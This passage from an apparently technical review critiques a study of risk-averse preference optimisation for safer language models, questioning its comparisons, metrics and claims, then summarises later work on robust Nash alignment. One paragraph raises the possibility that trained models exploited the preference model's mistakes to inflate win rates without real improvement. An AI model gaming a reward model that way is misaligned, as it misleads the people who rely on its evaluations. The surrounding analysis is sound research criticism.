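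The results in the other settings are weaker. The other three cautious IPO models all did slightly worse than neutral IPO on the most severe and the mildest prompts. Extragradient with $\tau = 5$ is better evidence for caution, since it beat neutral extragradient on every set, but its lead was only 1.7 to 3.3 points on three of them. More caution did not consistently help either. Raising $\tau$ from 5 to 10 improved results on every set, but lowering $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.125 worsened them on three. That drop may be noise, because with eight opponents, CVaR at 0.125 depends on only one of them.

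A larger problem is that the models compared in the table differ in two ways. Training scored each response against one opponent for the neutral models and eight for the cautious models, and using eight gives a much less noisy training signal even without a risk measure. Horwitz and colleagues also trained neutral models that average over eight opponents, which are the right comparison, and show the results in appendix figures. They describe the neutral and cautious eight-opponent models as "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts, where the table shows the biggest gain, so most of that gain probably came from the extra opponents.

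The evidence for risk aversion is stronger on the harder sets. Among the models in that comparison, entropic risk at $\tau = 10$ had the best worst-quarter score on three of the four sets, and the paper reports that neutral IPO fell far behind on both severity sets. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where a neutral model with only one opponent came within four points of the best result on those sets. Either the extra opponents made the neutral model worse there, or the difference is smaller than the paper's description suggests.

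The claim that caution does not reduce performance is also in doubt. According to the main text, the cautious models matched or exceeded neutral IPO against every opponent on random prompts, with safety gains of 1 to 3 points. But according to the appendix, the neutral eight-opponent models and the group-weighted one had the highest averages on the same prompts, both on safety and on the combined measure. If so, caution did reduce average performance.

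The tail-to-average ratio can't show whether one model performs better than another, because it can rise when performance falls. A model with an average of 80% and a worst-quarter average of 48% has a ratio of 60%. A model with 75% and 47% is worse on both measures, but its ratio is 63%.

The cautious IPO models also moved slightly further from the starting model than the neutral ones, so a neutral model with a smaller $\beta$ might have made some of the same gains. The cautious models' results varied less between repeated answers to the same prompt. Horwitz and colleagues present this as useful predictability, but less diverse answers would produce the same result.

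Half of each test result comes from the same preference model that guided training. If the models learned to exploit its mistakes, their preference win rates would rise without any real improvement. The safety half is more reliable because it comes from the cost model, which was not used in training.

The code is public and each model was trained on a single GPU, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with little compute. They could address most of these objections by training each method several times, using eight opponents for every model, and keeping KL divergence equal across models.

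### Severity weights are not annotator risk

Horwitz and colleagues also compared opponent risk with a method they call group distributionally robust optimisation (gDRO). Unlike the group robust training described earlier, their version fixed the weights in advance, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 for safe, low-severity, medium-severity and high-severity prompts. High-severity prompts would therefore count four times as much as low-severity ones even if the model handled the high-severity prompts well and the low-severity ones badly.

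A second version applied CVaR at 0.25 across the four classes. With equal class weights, this is the loss on the worst class, so the experiment tests a risk measure. But the classes describe the content of the examples, and the weighting acts on the outer training loss, so this version is closer to prompt risk over broad categories than to annotator risk.

According to the main text, both versions of group weighting scored a few points below the cautious game models against every opponent on random prompts. This conflicts with the appendix, where group weighting is among the methods with the highest averages for safety and combined wins. On the severity sets, group weighting beat the neutral models but was less consistent than opponent risk. At most, these results show that opponent risk did better than two particular ways of weighting severity classes.

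The experiment provides no evidence on annotator risk. One preference model supplied every judgement, so the training data had no record of which people disagreed. No model applied a risk measure to the pair sampler either. The paper's framework includes all four positions, but the experiment fully tests only one.

### Training on one tail and testing on another

The cautious models were trained on a tail of opponents, while the main results measure a tail of prompts. Opponent risk is calculated separately for each prompt. If a response has the same win rate against every opponent, its cautious score equals its average score, even if the policy handles that prompt badly.

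Opponent risk could still affect the worst eighth of prompts, because it may have its greatest effect where the policy is least consistent, and some of those prompts would be in that eighth. On a dangerous prompt, the policy may sometimes refuse well and sometimes comply. The cautious score depends mostly on how a response does against the policy's best answers, so a response that beats only the careless ones gets little credit. On an easy prompt, the policy's answers may all be similar, so caution would change little.

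If a fair comparison confirmed the gains, they would show that applying a risk measure to opponents improves results on hard prompts. We would still not know whether it works for the reason given, or whether it does better than applying a risk measure to individual prompts, which the experiment did not test.

A direct test of opponent risk would compare how each model does against the opponents that beat it most often. The paper has some evidence of this kind. On the most severe prompts, the $\tau = 10$ model won at least 80% of comparisons against each of the eight test opponents. But several of these opponents were easy to beat. At the two highest temperatures, the starting model wrote such poor text that every trained model beat it on nearly every prompt. Stronger opponents, including the other trained models, would make the test more demanding.

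### Later work on uncertain preferences

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest later work, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), makes a different part of the game robust. Its adversary chooses the rival policy, as in the ordinary preference game, and can also change the preference probabilities. The total change, measured as KL divergence summed over all pairs of responses to a prompt, must stay within a fixed limit.

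This protects against relying on narrow majorities. Turning a 55% preference into an even split uses about 0.005 of the budget, and doing the same to an 80% preference about 0.22, so the adversary can much more easily damage a policy that depends on many narrow wins. Opponent risk does not protect against this, because it treats each estimated win rate as correct and changes only how much each opponent counts.

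Solving the problem exactly can be intractable, so Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty per unit of change. Their algorithm updates the policy, its rival, the preference probabilities and the penalty rate together. The simplified problem never overstates the policy's guaranteed result, apart from a small adjustment for keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1. It can understate that result, and at $\beta = 0.1$ their general bound on this error is at least 2.5 times the budget. They prove convergence only for the average over all training steps, a kind of guarantee that Zhou and colleagues consider impractical for large models.

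The experiments covered small artificial games, choosing between continuations of film reviews with several annotator groups, and writing summaries. The baseline was Nash-MD, a risk-neutral algorithm by Munos and colleagues in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting one. In the artificial games, the robust policy had a better worst-case result than the baseline on every prompt. On summaries, outside language models preferred the robust policy's output in five of six configurations. Using outside judges avoids one weakness of the earlier experiment. The summary result supports robustness to wrong preference estimates, but it does not test whether applying risk measures to opponents helps.
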